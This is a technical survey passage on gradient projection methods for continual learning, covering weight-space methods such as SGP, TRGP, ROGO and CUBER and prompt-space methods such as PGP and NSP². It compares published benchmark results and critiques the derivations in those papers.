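With ResNet-18 and a separate output layer for each task, Adam-NSCL scored 73.77% on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, compared with 70.77% for EWC and 68.89% for OWM. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage over OWM partly to errors that accumulate in OWM's approximate matrix inverse. But the recursion OWM uses to compute that inverse is exact when α is constant, so the error seems more likely to come from OWM's use of batch averages, which Adam-NSCL avoids.

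They also varied a on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and on 25 tasks from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. Backward transfer is in percentage points:

| a | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: backward transfer | TinyImageNet: accuracy | TinyImageNet: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73.77% | −1.60 | 58.28% | −6.05 |
| 20 | 74.64% | −1.96 | 59.10% | −7.19 |
| 30 | 74.80% | −2.54 | 58.53% | −8.96 |
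| 40 | 74.94% | −2.86 | 58.22% | −10.14 |
| 50 | 75.03% | −2.98 | 57.14% | −11.57 |

Freeing more directions always increased forgetting. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy still rose because the network learned new tasks much better, but on the longer TinyImageNet sequence, accuracy peaked at 20 and then fell. A follow-up, *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance with Self-Supervision* (2025), keeps every direction and scales each one by its own factor instead of using a cut-off.

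*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) later applied the covariance version to model editing, where the goal is to change some facts in a language model while preserving others. It represents the knowledge to be preserved with 100,000 input vectors from facts on Wikipedia. Running SVD on all these vectors would take a lot of computation, but their covariance matrix has only as many rows and columns as the layer's input has dimensions. *AlphaEdit* computes the null space of this matrix once and reuses it for every edit.

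## Can a new task still build on an old one?

Strict projection blocks every update along the directions that old tasks used, even an update that would help them. Related tasks share many directions, so the restriction is tightest where earlier learning should be most useful. Several successors to GPM allow updates along some of the blocked directions. On split CIFAR-100 they gain between 1.5 and 3.6 points of accuracy, mostly by learning new tasks better, but they forget more, use more memory or take longer to train.

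### What strict projection gives up

In the two-weight model, suppose task A has the input (1, 1) and the correct answer 2, and training stopped slightly early, at weights (0.8, 0.8), where the output is 1.6. Task B has the input (2, 2) and the correct answer 4, and the network gives 3.2. B's gradient is therefore −0.8 × (2, 2) = (−1.6, −1.6), and a step of size 0.125 would move the weights to (1, 1), which solves both tasks. But strict projection removes the whole gradient because it lies along A's input, so both answers stay wrong. GEM would allow the step because it lowers A's loss.

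*TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes a harder case, where the new task has the same answers as the old one but every input has its sign flipped. If B's input is (−1, −1) and its answer is 2, the weights must add up to −2, while A needs them to add up to 2, so no weights solve both tasks. Yet the tasks are closely related, because reversing the sign of A's solution gives a solution for B. Strict projection can't use this, because B's gradient again lies along A's input.

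In the first case, the network only needs to be able to update its weights along the shared direction, but in the flipped-sign case it needs extra parameters that apply only to B.

### Scaled gradient projection: smaller steps along protected directions

GPM blocks all its stored directions equally, although old inputs usually have far more energy along some than along others. Saha and Roy (2023), in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, give each direction an importance between 0 and 1:

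λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ_max)

Here σᵢ is the direction's singular value, σ_max is the largest one, and α is a setting. With the importances on the diagonal of a matrix Λ, the projection for a dense layer becomes:

G ← G − GMΛMᵀ

Scaled gradient projection (SGP) keeps a fraction 1 − λᵢ of the gradient along each stored direction. In the earlier example with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.995 puts the first two directions in M. GPM reduces a gradient row (2, 3, 1) to (0, 0, 1). With α = 10, the importances are 1 and 0.55, and SGP leaves (0, 1.35, 1). With α = 1, it leaves (0, 2.45, 1). As α grows, SGP approaches GPM.

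After each new task, SGP computes importances from that task's inputs and adds them to the old ones, up to a maximum of 1. For a stored direction, the paper's formula uses a further SVD, but this reduces to replacing σᵢ with the square root of the new inputs' energy along that direction. If the second task's inputs are (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 1), their energies along the three axes are 18, 16 and 1. With α = 10, the second direction's importance rises from 0.55 to 1, and the third joins M with an importance of 0.77. GPM would now have no free direction left, while SGP still lets through 23% of the gradient along the third.

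SGP's constraints on updates therefore also grow as tasks accumulate, but more slowly. After 20 miniImageNet tasks, SGP fully blocked updates along only about 18% of the stored directions in the last layer before the classifier.

Scaling the gradient along a direction slows the weights' movement there but doesn't limit how far they eventually move. If a new task's inputs all lie along one direction and SGP keeps 45% of the gradient there, training needs roughly twice as many steps but can end at the same weights as it would without scaling, with the same forgetting. Scaling reduces forgetting more when the new task also has inputs along free directions, because more of the weight change then happens along those directions.

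Saha and Roy also trained an agent on six Atari games in turn, for 10 million steps each. SGP accumulated 12% more normalised reward than GPM. As in Adam-NSCL, Saha and Roy had to project the update that Adam computed, because feeding projected gradients into Adam caused catastrophic forgetting.

### TRGP: rescaling frozen weights for the new task

Trust region gradient projection (TRGP) leaves the protected part of the weights alone and learns a separate adjustment to it for each new task. It first looks for related old tasks, one layer at a time. If the columns of Bⱼ are the directions for old task j, and G is the new task's gradient before training starts, task j counts as related when:

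‖GBⱼBⱼᵀ‖ ≥ ε‖G‖

The experiments set ε to 0.5 and kept at most two related tasks per layer. For each one, TRGP learns a square scaling matrix Qⱼ, and the new task uses the effective weights:

W_eff = W + Σⱼ (WBⱼQⱼBⱼᵀ − WBⱼBⱼᵀ)

W changes only at right angles to the old directions, as in GPM. In the flipped-sign case, where the weights (1, 1) solve A, Q is a single number. Setting Q to −1 gives B the correct effective weights, (−1, −1), while A still uses (1, 1).

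The relatedness test seems to pick sensible tasks. When a network trained on a sequence of five datasets was learning to classify clothing, the test selected digits or letters as the most related task for nearly every layer, over colour photographs and house numbers. Selecting tasks separately for each layer gave 74.46% accuracy on split CIFAR-100, compared with 73.25% when one selection was used for the whole network.

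TRGP needs to know which task an input belongs to so that it can choose the right matrices. Benchmarks with a separate output layer for each task already require this label. But GPM doesn't need it on permuted digits, so TRGP's 96.34% there is probably not comparable with GPM's 93.91%.

The matrices can also take up a lot of memory. In *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that after 20 miniImageNet tasks, TRGP needed about 50 times as many extra parameters as there were in the original network, though Lin, Yang and colleagues call the increase marginal. The larger figure is plausible given the layer sizes. The network's widest layers take patches of 1,440 numbers and have 160 filters, so each has about 230,000 weights. If an old task uses 1,000 directions in such a layer, one scaling matrix has a million entries.

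### ROGO: reopening what the new task wants most

Yang and colleagues' own method, restricted orthogonal gradient projection (ROGO), avoids this growth. It selects part of the protected subspace, which they call the relaxing space, and stops blocking it. If the columns of U are the protected directions and those of V are an orthonormal basis for the relaxing space, the basic rule is:

G ← G − GUUᵀ + GVVᵀ

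ROGO chooses V by finding the main directions of the new task's gradients and looking for protected directions at a small angle to them. In most layers, the cosine of that angle had to be at least 0.9 or 0.95. Suppose the first two of three axes are protected and the new gradients all point along (0, 5, 1). GPM would leave only (0, 0, 1). The second axis has a cosine of 0.98 with the gradients, so ROGO reopens it and keeps all of (0, 5, 1).

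SGP relaxes the directions that mattered least to the old tasks. ROGO instead relaxes those that matter most to the new task, so it may reopen a direction that is vital to an old one. To limit the damage, ROGO changes the weights in the relaxing space through a scaling matrix S, with a penalty β‖S − I‖² that keeps S close to the identity. It then merges S into the shared weights, which saves memory but also changes the outputs on old tasks.

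Reopening directions did not improve accuracy on split CIFAR-100 without the penalty. ROGO scored 72.43% without it, compared with 72.48% for GPM, and 74.04% with β at 1. With β at 50 it scored 72.65%, because such a strong penalty nearly closes the space again.

Most of the reopened directions were in the convolutional layers. In its best run, ROGO reopened 26%, 11% and 14% of the protected directions in the three convolutional layers, and under 1% in the dense layers. This fits the pattern in GPM's stored directions, where tasks overlapped most in the convolutional layers.

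ROGO is also less sensitive to the energy threshold than GPM. GPM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell sharply once the threshold passed 0.97, while ROGO still did well at 0.98, presumably because it can reopen directions that a high threshold protects unnecessarily.

### CUBER: updates that should help old tasks

The methods so far try to help the new task. CUBER, which Lin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Not-Forgetting*, introduced, also tries to improve the old ones. It applies TRGP's relatedness test and then checks whether the old and new gradients point in similar directions:

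gⱼ·gₜ ≥ ε₂‖gⱼ‖‖gₜ‖

Here gⱼ is the loss gradient that CUBER stored when it finished task j, and gₜ is the current gradient of the new task. In each layer, CUBER handles an old task in one of three ways:

- If the overlap is small, it projects the gradient as GPM does.
- If the overlap is large but the gradients disagree, it projects and also learns a scaling matrix, as TRGP does.
- If the overlap is large and the gradients agree, it learns a scaling matrix and also allows updates along the old task's directions, with a penalty on how far the weights move along them.

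In the early-stopping example, A's stored gradient is (−0.4, −0.4) and B's gradient is (−1.6, −1.6). They point in the same direction, so CUBER lets the weights move towards (1, 1), and both tasks improve.

CUBER repeats the check at every step and returns to projection if the check fails, but the stored gradient soon goes out of date. Suppose B's correct answer were 6 instead of 4. At (1, 1), A is solved, but B's gradient is (−4, −4) and still agrees with A's stored gradient. The check would keep passing until (1.5, 1.5), where A's output is 3. Only the penalty and the scaling matrix limit how far the weights move. GEM would stop near (1, 1) because it recomputes A's gradient from stored examples.

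Lin, Fan and colleagues prove that the loss on the old task will not rise if the check passes at every step and the learning rate is small enough. The largest permitted rate is proportional to ε₂, which is zero in the main experiments, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. This limit is also proportional to the length of the old gradient, which is close to zero for a task that the network has learned well.

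CUBER produced positive backward transfer, but very little. On split CIFAR-100, the gain was 0.13 points in the main results and 0.22 in another table for the same setting. In a sequence where some tasks shared classes, old tasks gained 0.28 points on average with CUBER and lost 0.18 with TRGP. These gains are far smaller than the five points GEM achieved on rotated digits using stored examples.

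### Class gradient projection: a subspace for each class

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Class Gradient Projection For Continual Learning*, are worried about the opposite problem, that GPM protects too little and can leave a class with unusual inputs exposed. Class gradient projection (CGP) runs SVD on each class separately. If C is the matrix of one class's inputs to a layer, CGP keeps the fewest directions k that satisfy:

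‖Cₖ‖² ≥ ε‖C‖²

For later classes, CGP first removes the part that the stored directions already cover. In the earlier example with 99 inputs of (1, 0) and one of (0, 1), CGP would protect the second direction if the (0, 1) input had its own class, but not if all 100 inputs shared one class.

Separate subspaces for each class use up free directions faster, so CGP merges classes whose average activations are similar and finds directions for them jointly. It also adds a contrastive loss, which trains the network to give similar features to altered copies of an image and different features to other images. Chen and colleagues hope this will make the features general enough that later tasks need fewer changes. They report a 2.0% improvement over previous methods on CIFAR-100 from the per-class subspaces, merging and contrastive loss combined.

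### How much the relaxations gain

The table compares the published results of the four methods that relax GPM's constraint. Backward transfer is in percentage points, and training time is relative to GPM, with CIFAR-100 first and miniImageNet second.

| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: backward transfer | miniImageNet: accuracy | miniImageNet: backward transfer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
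| GPM | 72.48% | −0.9 | 60.41% | −0.7 | 1, 1 |
| SGP | 76.05% | about −1 | 62.83% | −1.5 | 1.16, 1.05 |
| TRGP | 74.46% | −0.9 | 61.78% | −0.5 | 1.65, 1.34 |
| ROGO | 74.04% | −1.4 | 63.66% | −0.1 | 1.62, 1.43 |
| CUBER | 75.54% | +0.1 | 62.67% | +0.2 | 1.86, 1.61 |
| All tasks together | 79.58% | – | 69.46% | – | – |

On CIFAR-100, with the same network and the same ten tasks, all four clearly beat GPM, mainly because they learned new tasks better. Straight after learning each task, SGP was about 5 points more accurate on it than GPM, and TRGP about 2 points. SGP has the highest final accuracy and needs only 0.1% more memory than GPM. However, Saha and Roy list a learning rate of 0.05 for SGP and 0.01 for GPM, whose score they took from the GPM paper, so some of SGP's 3.6-point lead may be due to the learning rate. A difference in learning rate can't explain CUBER's 3.1-point lead, since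 CUBER also used 0.01, but CUBER has to store scaling matrices and old gradients.

The miniImageNet results are much less convincing. GPM made 10 passes through each task's data, while TRGP and CUBER made up to 100. When Saha and Roy ran TRGP with 10 passes, it scored 60.93%, only half a point above GPM and well within the variation between runs. ROGO took its settings from both the GPM and TRGP papers, which use different numbers of passes. When Pham and colleagues reran GPM, it scored 63.56%, higher than the published figures for SGP, TRGP and CUBER. Results for the same method vary so much between runs that we can't tell from this benchmark whether relaxing the constraint helped.

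On the 20 tasks of related CIFAR-100 classes, the gains were smaller. TRGP scored 58.25% and SGP 59.05%, compared with GPM's 57.72%.

### Adding replay

All these methods use stored directions or gradients to estimate whether a change will harm an old task, while replay can measure the harm directly. In the early-stopping example, mixing A's example into B's training would lead the weights to (1, 1) and solve both tasks. Replay would not solve the flipped-sign case, where the best compromise gives an output of 0 on both tasks, an error of 2 on each. That case still needs something like TRGP's extra parameters.

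Hess and colleagues argue that replay and projection should complement each other, because replay improves the loss and projection improves the optimization path. Their main evidence is the stability gap, which appeared even when the network trained on all the data so far. A better loss alone evidently doesn't prevent the gap, so it makes sense to try changing the path as well.

By this division, SGP changes only the path, while ROGO and CUBER also change the loss through their penalties. The argument for changing both seems sound to that extent, and it is supported by the finding that ROGO did not beat GPM when its penalty was removed. The direct evidence is weaker. Adding GEM's correction to replay at the usual setting helped on rotated digits but halved accuracy on a CIFAR-100 test. Strict projection, as in OWM, also removes most of the gradient from replayed examples, though a relaxed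 projection should remove less.

FS-DGPM, a method from 2021, combines replay with a relaxed form of GPM. In Saha and Roy's comparison on split CIFAR-100, it scored 74.33% with 1,000 stored images, beating both GPM and plain replay, which scored 71.73% with 2,000 images. However, it lost about 3 points of accuracy to forgetting, took ten times as long to train as GPM, and scored below SGP, which stores no images. Most of the extra time went on searching for flatter regions of the loss. Replay and projection don't require this search, so combining them without it could be much faster.

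## How does projection work when only prompts are trained?

The methods so far restrict changes to a network's weights. In prompt tuning, the pretrained model stays frozen and training changes only a few added input vectors, called prompts. The model's answers on old tasks can still change, because later tasks often reuse the same prompts. Two methods from 2024 rely on conditions under which a prompt can change without affecting the model's outputs for old images. The first treats a prompt much like an ordinary weight and improves accuracy by 0.4 to 1.2 points on the two main benchmarks. The second accounts for how the prompt passes through the model's attention layers and gains 4 to 6 points, but its baseline forgets more.

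### Prompts in a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, the model in most of these experiments, cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 patches, and each token has 768 entries.

The tokens exchange information through self-attention. In each layer, three frozen matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and softmax converts each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Before self-attention, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each token's entries from every entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a frozen scale and shift to each entry.

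A prompt is an extra token with trainable entries. Image tokens attend to it as they do to each other, so its key and value affect their attention outputs.

*Learning to Prompt for Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced L2P, which keeps a pool of prompts and chooses some of them for each image. For CIFAR-100, the pool holds ten prompts of five tokens each. Every prompt has a trainable selection key, which is separate from the keys in attention. The frozen model turns the image into a feature vector, and L2P then adds the five prompts whose selection keys are closest to that vector. The choice depends only on the image, so L2P doesn't need a task label. The prompts and selection keys together have 46,080 parameters, about 0.05% of the model's size.

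*DualPrompt* (2022) divides the prompts into a general set that all tasks share and an expert set for each task. It uses prefix tuning, which prepends the trained vectors to the keys and values in attention. The paper also introduced the benchmark Split ImageNet-R, which divides 200 ImageNet classes into ten tasks of 20. Its images are paintings, cartoons and other renditions of those classes.

The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) describes these methods as treating continual learning as a problem of managing prompts rather than restricting weights. This prevents interference only if different tasks use different prompts. On a sequence of five very different datasets, replacing L2P's pool of prompts with a single prompt cut accuracy from 81.1% to 52.0%. On CIFAR-100, the tasks shared nearly all the prompts, so later tasks could overwrite what earlier ones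 had stored in them.

### Why orthogonality to old inputs is not enough

Keeping updates orthogonal to old inputs works for weights, but a prompt is itself an input to frozen layers, and it meets the image only inside the attention calculation. Write an image token x and a prompt p as rows. Leaving out LayerNorm and biases, the score between them is:

(xW_q)(pW_k)ᵀ = xW_qW_kᵀpᵀ

A prompt change Δp alters this score by xW_qW_kᵀΔpᵀ, so Δp must be orthogonal to xW_qW_kᵀ, rather than to x, to keep the score fixed. Suppose x is (1, 0) and xW_qW_kᵀ is (1, 1). The change (0, 1) raises the score by 1 even though it is orthogonal to x. The change (1, −1) isn't orthogonal to x, but it doesn't affect the score because it is orthogonal to (1, 1).

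Keeping the scores fixed would still not be enough, because the prompt's value changes too, and the image tokens receive a share of it.

LayerNorm complicates projection further because changing one entry of a prompt usually changes all the normalised entries. Without its scale and shift, LayerNorm turns (0, 2, 0, 2) into (−1, 1, −1, 1). Raising only the last entry to 6 gives about (−0.82, 0, −0.82, 1.63). A prompt change that is orthogonal to a direction before LayerNorm may therefore not be orthogonal to it afterwards.

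### Prompt Gradient Projection

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, made the first attempt to derive an orthogonality condition for prompts. Their method, PGP, starts by stacking the prompts p and the old image tokens x into one matrix Z. The paper writes the queries as W_qZ and the keys as W_kZ, so the matrix of scores is W_qZZᵀW_kᵀ. The outer matrices are frozen, which leaves ZZᵀ as the part to preserve. Its blocks are xxᵀ, which can't change, xpᵀ and its transpose, and ppᵀ. Replacing p with p + Δp gives:

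xpᵀ → xpᵀ + xΔpᵀ

ppᵀ → ppᵀ + pΔpᵀ + Δppᵀ + ΔpΔpᵀ

PGP drops the last term, ΔpΔpᵀ, as negligibly small. The blocks then stay the same if:

xΔpᵀ = 0 and pΔpᵀ = 0

The change to the prompts must be orthogonal to the old image tokens and to the old prompts. The first condition is the same as for a linear layer.

Dropping ΔpΔpᵀ is reasonable for one small step, but here Δp is the change over a whole task. If a prompt moves from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the change is orthogonal to the old prompt, yet the prompt's squared length doubles.

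The order of the matrices is a more serious problem. With tokens as the rows of Z, the queries have to be ZW_q, so the scores are ZW_qW_kᵀZᵀ. This puts the frozen matrices between Z and Zᵀ, so preserving ZZᵀ doesn't preserve the scores. PGP also leaves out the values and LayerNorm. L2P's classifier uses the model's outputs at the prompt positions, and a transformer layer adds its input to its output, so a changed prompt can reach the classifier even if every attention score stays the same.

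PGP finds the protected directions as GPM does, except that it runs SVD on the sum x + p, after compressing the two matrices to the same size. It treats any change orthogonal to the sum as orthogonal to both x and p, which isn't always true. If x is (1, 0) and p is (0, 1), the change (1, −1) is orthogonal to their sum, (1, 1), but to neither x nor p. In a follow-up, *Gradient Projection For Continual Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that summing can fail when the two sets of directions differ, and they add only pairs of similar directions. Stacking x and p in one matrix before the SVD would be simpler and would protect both.

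PGP also projects the updates to L2P's selection keys, which is meant to keep L2P selecting the same prompts for images from earlier tasks. The projection keeps the dot product between each key and an old image's feature vector fixed. But L2P ranks prompts by cosine similarity, which also depends on the key's length, so the selection can still change.

### Two conditions for attention

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Prompt Tuning in Null Space for Continual Learning*, work through the whole attention layer. Their method, NSP², puts four new prompts in each of the model's 12 layers and discards the prompts' own outputs after each layer. Only the outputs for the image tokens then need protection. The prompts affect those outputs in two ways, through the scores and through the values, so it is enough to keep two things fixed for old images:

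- the score between every image token and every prompt
- the weighted sum of the prompts' values that each image token receives

These requirements are stricter than necessary, because changes in the scores and the values could in principle cancel out. But they avoid having to solve an equation that contains softmax.

LayerNorm still stands between the prompts and both quantities. Lu and colleagues assume that each prompt keeps the same mean and standard deviation. LayerNorm then only rescales the change, and the requirements become linear:

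QW_kᵀΔPᵀ = 0

SΔP = 0

The rows of P are the prompts, the rows of Q are the queries of old image tokens, and S contains those tokens' attention weights on the prompts. The first condition limits the directions in which each prompt can move, and it includes the frozen matrices that PGP's condition omits. The second condition limits how the prompts can move together. For example, if an old token has equal attention weights on two prompts, one prompt can move by v only if the other moves by −v.

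The published conditions leave out two scaling factors. LayerNorm multiplies each entry of a prompt by a separate frozen scale, and in the first condition these scales belong between W_kᵀ and ΔPᵀ. In the earlier example, the change (1, −1) was safe for the direction (1, 1). If LayerNorm's scales are 1 and 2, the direction to protect becomes (1, 2), and the same change lowers the score. In the second condition, each prompt's change should first be divided by that prompt's standard deviation. Including both factors before computing the null spaces would correct the conditions with almost no extra computation.

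The two methods therefore make quite different assumptions:

| Part of the calculation | PGP | NSP² |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | Leaves them out | Includes them in the first condition |
| Values | Ignores them | Covers them with the second condition |
| LayerNorm | Ignores it | Assumes each prompt keeps its mean and standard deviation |
| Second-order term | Drops it | Has none, because it discards the prompts' outputs |

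### The approximate solution

NSP² satisfies both conditions by projecting on two sides. If U is the update that the Adam optimiser proposes, the actual change is:

ΔP = B₂UB₁

B₁ projects onto the null space of QW_kᵀ, and B₂ onto the null space of S. As in Adam-NSCL, the method projects the optimiser's update and stores covariance matrices instead of old images. Lu and colleagues also penalise changes in each prompt's mean and standard deviation, though they acknowledge that this is not an exact solution for keeping them steady.

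The null spaces are also approximate. Lu and colleagues found Adam-NSCL's cut-off, a fixed multiple of the smallest singular value, unsuitable for prompts, so they sort the singular values from largest to smallest and cut where the curve bends most sharply. B₂ has few free directions in any case, because four prompts give only four independent ways to combine their movements, and this rule always leaves one or two of them free.

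NSP² then weakens the protection slightly by mixing each projection with the identity matrix:

B ← ηB + (1 − η)I

The best η was between 0.94 and 0.97, so a few percent of the blocked update gets through.

The published algorithm also divides each projection matrix by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the number of free directions. This makes the steps much smaller. For example, if 400 of the 768 directions in B₁ are free, the norm is 20. With η at 0.97, B₁ then keeps about 8% of the update along free directions and 3% along protected ones. Some of NSP²'s advantage over unprotected training may therefore come from taking smaller steps after the first task. A baseline with an equally reduced learning rate would settle this, but the experiments don't include one.

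### Gains over each baseline

The table gives the 2024 results on ten tasks from each benchmark, without task labels. Each cell shows the score without projection, then the score with it. Forgetting is the average drop from each earlier task's best accuracy, in percentage points. VPT (visual prompt tuning) here means training the same prompts on every task with no protection.

| Method and baseline | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: forgetting | ImageNet-R: accuracy | ImageNet-R: forgetting |
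|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP on L2P | 83.8% → 84.3% | 6.6 → 5.6 | 60.4% → 61.4% | 9.0 → 8.0 |
| PGP on DualPrompt | 86.5% → 86.9% | 5.8 → 5.4 | 68.1% → 69.3% | 4.7 → 4.5 |
| NSP² on L2P | 84.1% → 86.8% | 6.4 → 4.2 | 61.3% → 64.7% | 9.3 → 6.8 |
| NSP² on VPT | 87.3% → 91.7% | 12.3 → 3.3 | 72.5% → 78.9% | 19.4 → 5.1 |

PGP's gains are small but consistent. On CIFAR-100 it improves on DualPrompt by 0.42 points, about the standard deviation of DualPrompt's three runs. L2P with PGP was about as accurate as L2P with 1,000 stored images for replay (84.2%), and less accurate than L2P with 5,000 (86.3%).

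Lu and colleagues also ran PGP on their VPT baseline, where there was much more forgetting to prevent. PGP raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only half a point, to 87.8%, and reduced forgetting from 12.3 to 12.0. NSP²'s first projection alone reached 90.6% and cut forgetting to 6.9. This gap is good evidence that it helps to follow the prompts through the frozen matrices, although the smaller steps may explain part of it. The second projection alone reached 88.7%, and the full method, with the LayerNorm penalty, reached 91.7%.

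NSP² had the highest accuracy of the 15 methods in Lu and colleagues' comparison, but not the lowest forgetting. On CIFAR-100, CODA-Prompt, which builds each prompt as a weighted sum of learned components, lost only 1.7 points to forgetting and reached 86.3% accuracy.

NSP²'s advantage over plain VPT grew on longer task sequences. With CIFAR-100 split into 50 tasks, NSP² scored 83.0% and VPT 70.5%. With ImageNet-R split into 100 tasks, NSP² scored 62.2% and VPT 49.7%. On that ImageNet-R split, NSP² lost 12 points to forgetting and barely beat the best competing method, which scored 61.8%.

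### What the pretrained backbone contributes

These scores are far above those of GPM and Adam-NSCL, but most of the difference comes from pretraining. When Qiao and colleagues gave L2P the task label on CIFAR-100, projection raised its score by only 0.1 points, from 97.43% to 97.53%. Adam-NSCL had scored 73.77% on the same kind of test, nearly 24 points below L2P without projection, because it trains a smaller network from scratch.

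The backbone's pretraining data, ImageNet-21K, also probably contained photographs of the classes that ImageNet-R shows as drawings and paintings.

Pretraining alone does not prevent forgetting. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the whole pretrained model on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks in turn gave 33.6% accuracy when the model had to choose among all 100 classes. Freezing the backbone and training without prompts gave 17.7%. Training on all the tasks together gave 90.9%, so the backbone was good enough, and sequential training caused the drop.

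Much of the recovered accuracy comes from parts of the method other than projection. On CIFAR-100, L2P scored 82.6% when Qiao and colleagues replaced its prompt pool with a single shared prompt, only a point below its score with the full pool. Plain VPT scored 87.3%, more than DualPrompt with PGP. VPT trains a separate classifier for each task and joins them for testing, so a later task can't overwrite an earlier classifier.

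A fairer measure of projection is the share of the gap between the baseline and joint training that it closes. NSP² closed about two-thirds of VPT's gap on CIFAR-100 and half on ImageNet-R. PGP closed 8% of L2P's gap on CIFAR-100 and 5% on ImageNet-R.

The quality of the backbone also affects how much projection helps. Qiao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 test with a backbone trained by DINO, which learns from images without labels. DualPrompt scored 64.2% and lost 23.9 points to forgetting. PGP raised its accuracy to 73.3% and cut forgetting to 10.3 points. On bird photographs with the same backbone, the gain was just 0.15 points, so weaker pretraining doesn't always make projection more useful.

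### Adapters and LoRA

Prompts are only one way to adapt a frozen model. An adapter is a small trainable bypass that shrinks a layer's input to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result again. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix. Both consist of weights, so the derivation for linear layers applies directly. If W_d is the matrix that shrinks the old input x, and W_u expands the result y = W_dx, the conditions are:

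ΔW_dx = 0 and ΔW_uy = 0

The first keeps y fixed, and the second then keeps the output fixed. In the experiments by Qiao and colleagues, y had only five or ten entries, so W_u had at most ten directions to divide among all tasks. A strict threshold could use these up quickly.

Their extended method, PEGP, covers adapters, LoRA, prefixes and prompts. They took the code of LAE, which limits forgetting by keeping a slow-moving average of the trained parameters. Removing that average gave the baseline, and adding projection gave PEGP. The table shows accuracy after ten tasks, with forgetting in brackets, for bypasses of width ten and prompts of length ten:

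| Method | CIFAR-100: baseline | CIFAR-100: LAE | CIFAR-100: PEGP | ImageNet-R: baseline | ImageNet-R: LAE | ImageNet-R: PEGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 79.2% (13.8) | 85.1% (6.7) | 85.4% (6.4) | 62.0% (19.7) | 70.8% (9.9) | 71.7% (5.9) |
| LoRA | 79.5% (12.6) | 85.0% (6.9) | 85.1% (6.2) | 61.5% (18.3) | 69.4% (10.9) | 70.5% (6.0) |
| Prompt | 78.9% (9.9) | 84.2% (5.8) | 84.7% (5.5) | 59.0% (11.8) | 68.6% (6.1) | 69.3% (5.9) |

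Projection is much more accurate than training with no protection against forgetting, but the moving average is nearly as accurate. PEGP's clearest advantage is on ImageNet-R with adapters and LoRA, where its forgetting is four to five points lower than LAE's.

PEGP projects gradients without L2P's prompt selection. Qiao and colleagues had argued in the PGP paper that projection needs a task label and that selecting prompts removes this need. They now report that projection works well without task labels or prompt selection.

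### Keeping images and text aligned

CLIP, a vision-language model, has one encoder for images and another for text. It was trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors. To classify an image, it compares the image's vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog", so it can recognise classes it was never trained to classify. This is called zero-shot classification, and fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks tends to damage it.

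PEGP, which uses gradient projection, prevented about half of CLIP's loss in zero-shot accuracy. When Qiao and colleagues trained CLIP on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, its zero-shot accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 75.4% to 70.6% without PEGP and to 72.8% with it. When they trained it on ImageNet instead, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 66.7% to 52.9% without PEGP and to 59.9% with it. For CLIP, PEGP also averages two models, one trained with projection and one without, so projection may not account for the whole improvement.

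The protected directions come from images in the tasks learned since pretraining. CLIP's original training data are unavailable, so projection may not protect directions that the model's other abilities depend on.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing the Modality Gap*, therefore combine projection with distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. They train only the feed-forward layers of CLIP's image encoder, which are ordinary linear layers, so the attention problem doesn't arise. As in Adam-NSCL, they keep one covariance matrix of old inputs for each layer, but they scale each task's contribution to the same size so that no task dominates.

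The prompt-tuning method frees the weakest directions, which together hold up to 15% of the total energy, compared with at most 5% in GPM's experiments. Replacing this energy limit with a cut-off at 50 times the smallest value, the kind of rule Adam-NSCL uses, reduced final accuracy from 87.6% to 83.6%.

The distillation part uses 1,000 ImageNet images with captions. The original CLIP computes how similar each image is to each caption in a batch, and the new model learns to reproduce these similarities from image to text and from text to image. This preserves relations between the two encoders that the task data may not cover.

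The main benchmark is a sequence of 11 datasets, including cars, food, flowers and satellite images. Final accuracy is the average over all the datasets at the end of training. Zero-shot accuracy is the accuracy on datasets the model has not yet trained on, where the original CLIP scores 65.4%.

| Method | Zero-shot accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 64.0% | 80.7% |
| Projection only | 61.3% | 86.5% |
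| Both | 65.2% | 87.6% |

Projection mainly protects the tasks learned during the sequence, while distillation mainly protects CLIP's pretrained knowledge. With both, final accuracy is close to the 89.2% from fine-tuning a separate model for each dataset. Distillation slows training to 1.48 seconds per step, compared with 0.63 for projection alone.

Peng, Liu and colleagues also tracked the modality gap, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between matching images and captions. It is about 0.3 for the original CLIP on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. Fine-tuning on a dataset should change the gap there, because training brings its images and captions closer together, but the researchers treat changes on other datasets as a warning sign. Among the methods they compared, those with less stable gaps also lost more accuracy, though a correlation across a few methods doesn't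 show that a changing gap causes the loss. Two earlier methods did well on zero-shot classification but got worse at finding the right caption for a Flickr30k photograph, so classification scores alone can miss damage to the alignment between images and text.

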